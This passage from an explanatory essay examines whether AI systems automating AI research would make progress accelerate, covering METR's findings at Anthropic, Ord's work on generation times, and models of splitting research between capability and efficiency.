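Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that better software has the same effect on the score as more training compute, so tripling either adds about seven points. Because the score already behaves like a logarithm, this corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. They estimate that software and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they put returns to research at 1. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, and to reach it, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort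 by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research productivity would have to rise by about 15% when its staff switch from the older model to the newer one.

Cunningham and colleagues start their estimate of the actual effect in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, another recent model, the company's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point (the 16th root of 4 is 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period.

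The fourfold figure is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4% a point. Engineering is also only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third in research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the fourfold gain raises research effort by only about 3% a point.

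But the 9% is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. If returns were 2 instead of 1, each point would have to add only 8%, which is below the 9% estimate, but if they were 0.5, each point would have to add 31%. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on the share of research budgets spent on running AI systems, though they cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

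The 6.5 could also be too high if computing power is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms help mainly at large scale. In an extreme model in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix, capability stops rising once software gets too far ahead of the computing power available for training. An AI workforce could then keep finding better algorithms without benefiting from them.

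### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI can help a company improve its algorithms without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from "broad" ones, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities enter the feedback loop. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, while AI improves much more slowly at work that is harder to check or find data for.

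The distinction also applies within AI research. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing power needed for that stage to almost nothing, the run would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A low limit on possible improvement can also produce one. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed.

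Early acceleration will probably include such spurts, because the improvements AI can find most easily are also the easiest to test. A laboratory could meet the 15% threshold for a while and then fall below it. But a narrow system might discover something with broad effects, such as a way for models to learn from much less data.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

So far, AI systems have improved only software. They could also design better chips, and robots could build more of them. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates the probability that each kind of feedback alone would sustain accelerating progress at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures assume that people don't slow the process down, for example through regulation.

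The estimate of r for chip technology starts at about 5 for all inputs, or 3 for research labour alone. It is doubled because more computing power also allows larger and more capable models, then lowered to about 4 as the easy discoveries run out, and somewhat further because experts think current chips are approaching physical limits. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so r is at least one unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Better robots would push it higher.

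When several kinds of feedback operate together, their r values add up. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips, and AI research labour grows by 1% a month. By the earlier rule for a growing team, software then improves by 0.7% a month and chips by 0.5%. The amount of AI labour depends on both, so it now grows by 1.2% a month, faster than before, even though neither kind of feedback could sustain acceleration alone. In what they describe as a rough research note, the three researchers estimate a 75% chance that software and chip technology together can sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three kinds of feedback together can. Some risks would weaken every kind of feedback at once, such as extra intelligence turning out not to help much with research.

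*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general model of an economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the condition is that each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

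In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and adding 5% automation in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this if task automation advances fast enough. This is a much stronger result than the software-only estimates suggest, because a software r below one can be enough if other sectors make up the difference. It also depends on more quantities that nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues count five more elasticities that would have to be estimated to add the economic feedback to their own condition.

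One of those is the effect of AI capability on economic output, which looks small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the feedback can also work through a single company, when better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. Feedback through the wider economy would take longer, which is one reason they concentrate on software.

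### Has AI already sped up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

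METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but calls that share very uncertain. If software and computing power each contributed half of the earlier progress, as Forethought assumes, and the contribution of computing power hasn't changed, software progress must have sped up about 2.8-fold to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. That exceeds the twofold speed-up at the low end of Forethought's range for full automation, even though Anthropic's researchers still use AI mostly as an assistant.

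In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. They said the company's most capable internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. Even if the answers were accurate, 12 times the labour would raise research input only about 2.3-fold with Ho and Whitfill's weights, which is much closer to METR's figure.

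The benchmark figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so some of the acceleration may be in narrow capabilities. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 without the newest internal models.

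Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it is hard to tell by how much.

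OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of research tasks by themselves in March and 46% in October, among tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

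OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers value the agents highly, but they don't measure how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

Neither company's figures show that progress would keep accelerating with fixed inputs. Anthropic's training compute kept growing while METR measured the company's pace of progress, even if the growth didn't speed up. A constant boost from AI assistants would also look like an acceleration in a comparison of two periods, even if each improvement didn't make the next one come sooner. To distinguish a constant boost from progress that keeps accelerating by itself, METR would need to measure whether the pace keeps rising as the models improve, and how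 much of any rise comes from additional computing power and staff. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion.

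## How much depends on the time each round of improvement takes?

In the continuous feedback equation, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In a real laboratory, researchers have to find a better method, train a model with it and test the result before the new model can help with the next improvement. Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds in his August 2026 paper that this delay makes it much harder for an intelligence explosion to reach infinity by a fixed date.

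Suppose each round raises A by its own square:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

From 2, A goes to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is faster than exponential growth, because the rounds multiply A by 3, then 7, then 43. But A is still finite after any number of rounds, so if each round takes a year, it is finite at every date. In the continuous version, A rises at a rate of A² per year. It also starts at 2, but reaches infinity after six months, before the version with rounds has finished its first one. (These figures are illustrative calculations.)

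The continuous version reaches infinity because its gains compound infinitely often within those six months. When growth occurs at a rate of A², the frequency of compounding determines whether the result is finite or infinite. It matters less for ordinary exponential growth, as with a savings account that pays interest daily instead of yearly.

### Generation time and doubling time

Ord calls the time one full round takes the generation time, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for nuclear chain reactions. It is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which also depends on how much a round achieves:

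doubling time = generation time ÷ log₂(level after the round ÷ level before it)

A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. In the series from 2 to 1,806, the doubling time falls from 7.6 months to 4.3 and then 2.2, and it keeps falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at a year. A forecaster who tracked only doubling times could easily conclude that A was about to become infinite.

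Ord's main theorem gives two conditions that must both hold for growth without limit by a fixed date, which he calls singular growth. The generation times of all the rounds must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit in before the date. The gains must also add up to more than any finite amount.

Even if each round is shorter than the last, an unlimited number of rounds may not fit into a finite time. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, but so slowly that the first 12,367 rounds take ten years. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, all of them together take less than 20 months.

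The roboticist Hans Moravec came across nearly the same boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers produce more knowledge. He first assumed that every innovation multiplies the effect of all the others, which leads to infinity in finite time. He considered this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions, all of which he expected to avoid the infinity. Growth is only exponential when computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but it still reaches infinity in finite time when computing power rises with the square of knowledge.

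A can become infinite by a fixed date even if each round adds very little to it. Ord compares two processes. In the first, rounds shorten as 1/n and each round multiplies A by 2^A, but A stays finite at every date. In the second, rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A, yet A becomes infinite after about a century if the first round takes a year. If both processes start with A at 1 and a first round of a year, then after a little over two years A has 620 digits in the first process and is about 3 in the second. Whether A becomes infinite in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much progress the model predicts over the next few years.

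### Rounds of two years, one year, six months

Ord's version of a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) is a simple example of rounds that shrink fast enough. Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving computers and take two years to double computing speed. They run on the computers they improve, so they then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

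Solomonoff's original equations are continuous and start more slowly, with the computing power a dollar buys doubling every four years. Each year, society spends a fixed sum on artificial computer scientists. If that sum could buy a workforce as large as the human one at starting prices, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Spending less delays the infinity but doesn't prevent it. Solomonoff didn't expect the equations to hold all the way to infinity, but he thought the scientific community could very likely become at least 100 times as large in those 11 years.

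In the simplified series, the tenth round would take 34 hours and the twentieth would take two minutes. In those two minutes, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a better chip. Faster thinking speeds up only the design. Ord also mentions that chip research is getting harder and that chips have physical limits.

*Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a weaker form of the feedback, in which Intel's human engineers get much faster computers on their desks. It guesses that the doubling time of chip performance would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because computing power isn't what limits the engineers. Solomonoff's researchers would gain far more from faster computers because they are programs, but the factory would still take as long as before.

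With a fixed delay in each round, computing speed no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows quickly. If manufacturing added three months to every round in the simplified series, computing speed would still double 24 times in the first ten years, a 17-million-fold improvement. After that it would double about every three months.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Continuous equations also allow growth of this kind, but only in a narrow range of cases. To find out whether A reaches infinity in a finite time, Ord divides each small gain in A by the rate of growth at that level to get the time the gain takes, then adds up these times from the starting level upwards. When the rate is A², the total is finite. When the rate is A · log A, the total is infinite, so A never reaches infinity but grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially.

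Ord gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Total progress is then proportional to A · log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form earlier, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge.

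In 2003 Moravec studied a slight variant, A · (1 + log A), which suits the running example because it also works when A starts at 1. If progress starts at 1% a month, software under this equation is 10 times as good after ten years, about 22,500 times as good after twenty and 2.9 quadrillion times as good after thirty, but it never becomes infinitely good. With the previous section's AI workforce and an r of 1.2, software starts improving at the same rate and becomes infinitely good after 83 years, but it is only 87 times as good after thirty.

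Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring the infinity back. Ord accepts that duplicated research or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of such a narrow range. But the range is no longer narrow if improvement comes in rounds that can't get arbitrarily short, because then any process in which the gain per round rises more than proportionally with A grows faster than exponentially and never reaches infinity.

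This affects how forecasters should read early evidence. Suppose a laboratory's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would be finite at every date, even though the early figures would suggest a coming infinity under the standard equation. Singular growth depends on how A behaves at every higher level, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion.

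### What would become infinite?

The answer also depends on what A measures. Researchers often rate chess programs on the Elo scale, which is based on the logarithm of a player's strength. Steady progress in Elo points is therefore exponential progress in the odds of winning. Ord points out that progress in AI in general can also be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another.

If A passes every level by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching to a logarithm doesn't remove the infinity. Switching to a scale with a maximum can. For example, a system that gets 90%, 99% and then 99.9% of its tasks right goes an average of 10, 100 and then 1,000 tasks between failures. If it became perfect, the number of tasks between failures would be infinite, but its accuracy would be 100%.

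Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean an AI system never fails at the kinds of routine computer work METR tests. The system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might do the same work with much less computing power. Even unlimited effective compute might not produce general intelligence, because performance could level off on work that a computer can't check.

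### A shortest possible round

Besides the software ceilings already described, Ord considers a minimum generation time, the least time a round of improvement can take, and finds it a particularly likely limit. A round can take seconds for a change to an AI system's scaffolding, months for better initial training, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly predicts the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, where companies have to build new factories.

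Adding a minimum round time to the running example shows how much that minimum matters. Suppose the first round takes a year and makes software 12.7% better, which is 1% a month. Each later round brings the same percentage gain but takes 10% less time than the last, until rounds reach the minimum. The table gives illustrative results.

| Shortest possible round | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
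|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (rounds never shorten) | 3.3 times | 10.9 times | 36 times |
| 6 months | 6.8 times | 74 times | 802 times |
| 3 months | 15.6 times | 1,849 times | 219,000 times |
| 1 month | 51 times | 86 million times | 143 trillion times |
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |

Before the laboratory reaches the minimum, its growth is faster than exponential. Afterwards it is exponential again, at a higher rate. Ord expects a real explosion to follow this pattern. AI would speed up human-paced exponential growth until it became machine-paced, and growth would eventually flatten as A approached a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the training data, from neural networks as a method or from silicon chips, so an explosion might stop far below the highest possible intelligence.

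### Can developers keep shortening the rounds?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which predates Ord's paper, makes the most direct argument against a long delay. In it, Tom Davidson estimates that the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of software, with a range from two to more than ten. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling of training efficiency. The total rises from five doublings to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect if software would otherwise need to double only once, because the total then rises from one doubling to two.

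Davidson found longer delays in a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly, before developers have had time to shorten their training runs. The table gives the months until software becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
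| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These results show that retraining needn't stop progress from accelerating, but they don't refute Ord. The estimate of six doublings assumes that developers can keep halving the training time forever, which he doubts. The spreadsheet updates the AI continuously instead of in separate rounds, so it can reach infinity for the same reason as any other continuous model.

Changes that need no retraining, such as better prompts or tools, have much shorter rounds. Forethought leaves them out of these calculations and says they could allow a very fast explosion. Ord expects them to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. An agent could repeatedly redesign its own scaffolding, but he thinks this alone is very unlikely to lead to unlimited growth. Knowing how much of the possible improvement requires new training runs would settle the disagreement, but neither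 estimates this.

A ceiling on software may also make the distinction irrelevant. Forethought puts the room left in software at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. With growth by squares, the series starting from 2 would pass the top of that range in six rounds. With smaller gains, the minimum round length matters long before the ceiling does. At 12.7% a round, the running example would need about 25 years to improve by 11 orders of magnitude, the middle of Forethought's range, if rounds could shrink to one month. It would need about 57 years if they could shrink only to three months.

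In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said he thought an intelligence explosion was credible but probably wouldn't happen. In his paper, he doesn't treat the fact that progress would stay finite as reassuring. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. This would help forecasters, because in the middle row of Davidson's table the forecast rises from 10 months to 16 if the first run takes 100 days instead of 30.

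## What happens when effort is split between capability and efficiency?

Most of the equations so far describe software with a single number, A, so they leave out researchers' choice of what to improve. In a real laboratory, one group might look for training methods that make the next model more capable, while another makes the current model cheaper to run. The two groups compete for the same staff and chips.

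The simplest way to include this choice is to use the central equation twice. Let Q be capability, E running efficiency, and s the share of research effort that goes to capability:

rate of change of Q = δ · (s · L)^λ · Q^(1−β)

rate of change of E = δ · ((1 − s) · L)^λ · E^(1−β)

This two-part model and the results calculated from it below are illustrations, not published work. The model relies on the strong assumptions that both kinds of research start out equally productive and get harder at the same rate, that a discovery about one never helps with the other, and that researchers duplicate only the work of colleagues in their own group. Q and E both start at 1. As in the running example, a team that puts all its effort into one of them improves it by 1% a month at first.

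### A human team that divides its effort

The table shows the capability that a human team of fixed size reaches after 30 years if it works only on capability, and if it splits its effort equally between capability and efficiency.

| Difficulty (β) | All effort on capability | Even split, λ = 1 | Even split, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 times | 6.0 times | 12.8 times |
| 0.5 | 7.8 times | 3.6 times | 5.2 times |
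| 1 | 4.6 times | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |

If problems don't get harder (β = 0) and researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), splitting the team in half reduces the final multiple to the square root of what the full team would achieve. The loss is smaller when problems get harder, and smaller still when researchers duplicate work, because half the team then achieves more than half the original rate. When λ is 0.5, it achieves 71%.

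The table shows only capability, but the divided team has also improved efficiency by the same factor. If the total work AI systems do is proportional to Q × E, an even split loses nothing when β is zero and λ is 1, because the two factors of 6.0 multiply to about 36.6, the same gain as from undivided effort. With β at 1, the split gives a larger gain, 7.8 instead of 4.6, because the team has two sets of easy discoveries to make.

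But multiplying Q by E assumes that more copies can make up for less ability. If a model can't plan an unfamiliar synthesis, running six copies of it won't help a chemist who needs that plan.

### When efficiency supplies the researchers

Once AI systems do the research, efficiency work also increases the effort available for later research. The AI workforce here grows in proportion to E, rather than to the software level as in the earlier feedback equation, so only efficiency work adds researchers. The table shows capability at the end of three plans, with λ and β both at 1.

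| Plan | 10-year plan | 20-year plan | 30-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effort on capability | 2.2 times | 3.4 times | 4.6 times |
| Even split throughout | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6.0 times |
| Efficiency first, capability for the last 100 months | 2.2 times | 5.1 times | 14.5 times |

If all effort goes to capability, the workforce never grows, and capability rises by 1% of its starting level every month. With an even split, capability rises half as fast at first, but the workforce grows by 0.5% a month, and after about 21 years capability is higher than if all effort had gone to it.

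The last plan does even better over 20 or 30 years. In its 30-year version, the laboratory works only on efficiency for 260 months, which makes the workforce 13.5 times as large, and then puts that whole workforce on capability.

### When to switch

The date of the switch follows from comparing what one month of work achieves on each side. Suppose R months remain, and the laboratory will spend all of them on capability after this one. If it works on capability this month too, it gains g · E, where g is the starting rate of 1% a month. If it works on efficiency instead, the workforce is larger by a proportion g in each of the R remaining months, which adds g · R times as much capability as the laboratory gave up. Efficiency work is therefore worthwhile as long as g · R is above one, and the laboratory should switch when

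time left = 1 ÷ g

At 1% a month, that is 100 months before the end. The same answer comes from writing out final capability for a plan of T months that switches after τ months,

final Q = 1 + g · (T − τ) · e^(g·τ)

and finding the τ at which it is highest.

Economists would recognise doing efficiency work before capability work as investment before consumption. Efficiency work improves the means of doing research, and capability work uses those means to produce what the laboratory ultimately wants. Early efficiency work benefits research for a long time, while efficiency work in the final month comes too late to help.

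The exact date of the switch to capability has a fairly small effect on the result. A 30-year plan that switches 50 months before the end still reaches 12.1 times the starting capability, and one that switches 200 months before the end reaches 10.9 times. A mistake about the end date matters much more. The laboratory works only on efficiency for almost 22 years, so if its funding ran out after 20, its systems would be 11 times as efficient as at the start but no more capable. An even split would already have raised capability 3.3-fold by then.

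At 1% a month, the laboratory shouldn't work on efficiency at all if it has less than 100 months left. A company trying to beat a rival to a particular capability within five years would be in that position. At 10% a month, the switch from efficiency to capability comes ten months before the end. A two-year plan would therefore spend its first 14 months on efficiency and raise capability 5.1-fold, compared with 3.4-fold for capability work alone.

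The rule also applies only if self-improvement works. Hall (2007) noted in *Self-improving AI* that researchers had tried and consistently failed for half a century to build systems that improve themselves indefinitely. In the two-part model, such failure means that g is close to zero for efficiency work, so 1 ÷ g is longer than any realistic plan.

### Duplication, difficulty and spillovers

A sudden switch is best only because λ is 1. With a lower λ, the first few researchers on either side achieve much more than the last few, so leaving one side empty is wasteful. When λ and β are both 0.5, the best share of effort for efficiency has an exact formula:

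share on efficiency = tanh²(g · R ÷ 2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from zero towards one as its input grows. In a 30-year plan, the laboratory should start with 90% of its effort on efficiency, divide its effort equally between efficiency and capability with about 15 years left, and still devote 21% to efficiency with 100 months left.

This gradual plan raises capability 15.5-fold, compared with 12.8-fold for an even split throughout and 10.4-fold for the best plan with a sudden switch. Duplication can therefore make a simple even split better than a carefully timed switch.

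Higher difficulty (β) favours an earlier switch. For any β, with λ at 1, the laboratory should switch when the time left equals one divided by efficiency's current growth rate. If β is 1, this rate stays at 1% a month, and the switch comes after almost 22 years of a 30-year plan. If β is 2, the switch comes after about 11 years, because gains become harder to find faster than the larger workforce can make up for, and growth slows. If β is 0.5, efficiency growth accelerates and efficiency reaches infinity after 200 months, so the rule can't be used for longer plans.

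The best time to switch depends on how hard efficiency research is, but not on how hard capability research is. If capability research alone became harder, the laboratory would achieve less but should switch at the same time, because it would still want to maximize total work on capability.

The case for working on efficiency first is weaker if capability work also improves efficiency. A better training algorithm, for example, might make a model both more capable and cheaper to run. If capability work raises efficiency at half the rate that dedicated efficiency work would, the laboratory gives up less by switching to capability early, and the best time to switch moves from 100 to about 139 months before the end.

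Capability could also make each AI researcher more productive. Suppose the effective research workforce is Q × E, with λ and β still at 1. If all the effort goes into capability, Q grows by 1% a month and reaches 36.6 times its starting level after 30 years. With an even split, both Q and E become infinite in less than 17 years. For a given total of Q and E, their product is largest when they are equal, so keeping them equal builds up the workforce fastest.

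A human bottleneck has the opposite effect, because it limits how much extra AI labour a laboratory can use. If people have to approve every experiment and can't keep up with more than three times the original AI workforce, efficiency work stops helping research after 110 months. Capability then reaches 8.5 times its starting level in 30 years instead of 14.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* studies a more general bottleneck and concludes that capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

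### Research that chooses its own direction

Economists have studied similar choices in the theory of directed technical change, associated mainly with Daron Acemoglu. In his models, companies improve whichever input will earn them the most. Improvements to an abundant input have a larger market, while improvements to a scarce one fetch a higher price. If the inputs can easily replace each other (σ above one), market size matters more and companies direct more research to the abundant input. If the inputs are complements, they direct more to the scarce one.

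For AI, this would mean that if extra copies are a poor replacement for ability, a laboratory with millions of cheap but limited systems should work on capability. It should switch to efficiency once it has very capable systems that it can barely afford to run. Research would then tend to keep the two in balance without anyone planning it. If copies could easily replace ability, a small lead in either capability or efficiency could attract still more research and keep growing.

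Models of an intelligence explosion haven't yet included much of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates capability from efficiency, but makes both depend on a single level of technology through fixed exponents, so researchers in the model can't choose to improve one faster than the other. The paper does work out the best division of tasks between people and AI systems at each moment. It leaves to future research how a laboratory should divide its chips between running AI researchers, experimenting and training new models.

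Ord writes that the best path presumably involves improving both intelligence and efficiency. The two-part model supports this when research overlaps or when capability makes researchers more productive. But when λ is 1 and there are no spillovers, the best plan in the model is to improve only one at a time.

### What ten times more effective compute buys

In practice, a laboratory can often use the same discovery to improve either capability or efficiency, so the split also depends on how much of one it can trade for the other, which is unknown.

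In the Redwood Research essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses how AI systems that already match the best human researchers would improve with more effective compute. Each tenfold increase might allow three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher in its profession. A system comparable to the 1,000th best software engineer would become comparable to the 50th best. To extend the ranking past the best human engineer, Greenblatt imagines choosing the best engineer from a growing number of Earths.

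Greenblatt's median estimate is that software progress would multiply effective compute by about a million in the first year after AI systems take over AI research. Applying his exchange rate six times gives about 700 times as many copies and nearly four times the speed. He guesses that a laboratory would start with 20,000 systems thinking 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to a million researchers. A year later, with some rounding, it would have 20 million systems thinking 200 times as fast as a person, equivalent to four billion researchers, not counting the systems' greater ability.

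In the efficiency-only models, a million-fold rise in A means a million times as much AI labour. Under Greenblatt's trade, labour rises only about 2,800-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is 57% of the gain possible if every improvement could go into copies and speed. The other 43% goes to greater ability. This suggests a fairly even split, but it describes how a laboratory uses its gains, not how it assigns its researchers.

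Greenblatt gives two reasons for not putting all effort into capability. Some work benefits more from many parallel workers than from smarter ones. A laboratory that wants to fit many generations of AI into one year also needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models. If it always trained the most capable model possible, it would complete fewer rounds of improvement.

He prefers to measure ability in standard deviations among people in a profession, and estimates that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations. GPT-4 scored around one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on several exams, and he thinks it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 also improved by about one standard deviation at each step on programming and mathematics contests.

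Other comparisons give very different rates. Human brain size and intelligence scores suggest two to six standard deviations, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four, or closer to one when it can't search through possible moves during play.

At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, a million-fold increase would take AI systems from slightly below the best people to about six standard deviations above them. There is no human evidence of what a researcher that capable could do. The best researchers at AI companies seem to achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that more ability still helps near the top of the human range. Greenblatt accepts that the benefit could fall sharply just beyond that range. He describes the essay as more speculative and confusing than his usual work. The exam scores are also weak evidence about research ability.

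### Trading training against running compute

Developers have more experience with a related exchange, in which they spend more computing power on training a model and less on running it. For language models, the basic quantities are

training compute = 6 · N · D

running compute per token = 2 · N

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and extra training data can make up for some of the lost ability. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than would minimise training cost alone, so that it could get good performance from models that cost less to run.

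Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much compute this and several other techniques can trade between training and inference. The table shows the largest trade they found for each technique, converted from orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Extra compute | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16 times for training | 5 times for running |
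| Removing unneeded connections from a model | about 10 times for training | about 10 times for running |
| Searching more possible moves in a game | 40 times for running | 40 times for training |
| Generating many answers that are costly to check | 28 times for running | 10 times for training |
| Generating many answers that are cheap to check | 1 million times for running | 1,000 times for training |

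Each exchange has limits. In the board game Hex, search substituted less well for training as the program approached perfect play, until only one combination of the two was enough. Techniques that work in similar ways also interfere with each other, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected combining techniques to yield savings of only about 100- to 1,000-fold in most cases.

They also pointed out that a company could preview the abilities of next-generation models by using more compute to run an existing one. On at least some tasks, the existing model might match one trained with 100 times as much compute, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Such a system would be too expensive to offer to millions of customers, but the company could use a few copies for its own AI research. This would in effect trade efficiency for capability without training a new model.

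Reasoning models, which appeared after that study, seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, a research institute focused on risks from advanced AI, compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that another, trained with ten times as much compute, reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, though MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Both numbers are within the 10- to 100-fold range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for most language tasks.

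Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reports that using ten times more compute to run a model often improves performance as much as using three to ten times more for its initial training. The paper partly relies on Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

### How much to spend on each

If a laboratory knows how much extra training compute it needs to reduce the compute for running a model, it can work out which split uses the least in total. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it. By using ten times as much compute for training, the laboratory can run the model with a tenth as much and get the same performance. It then needs 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

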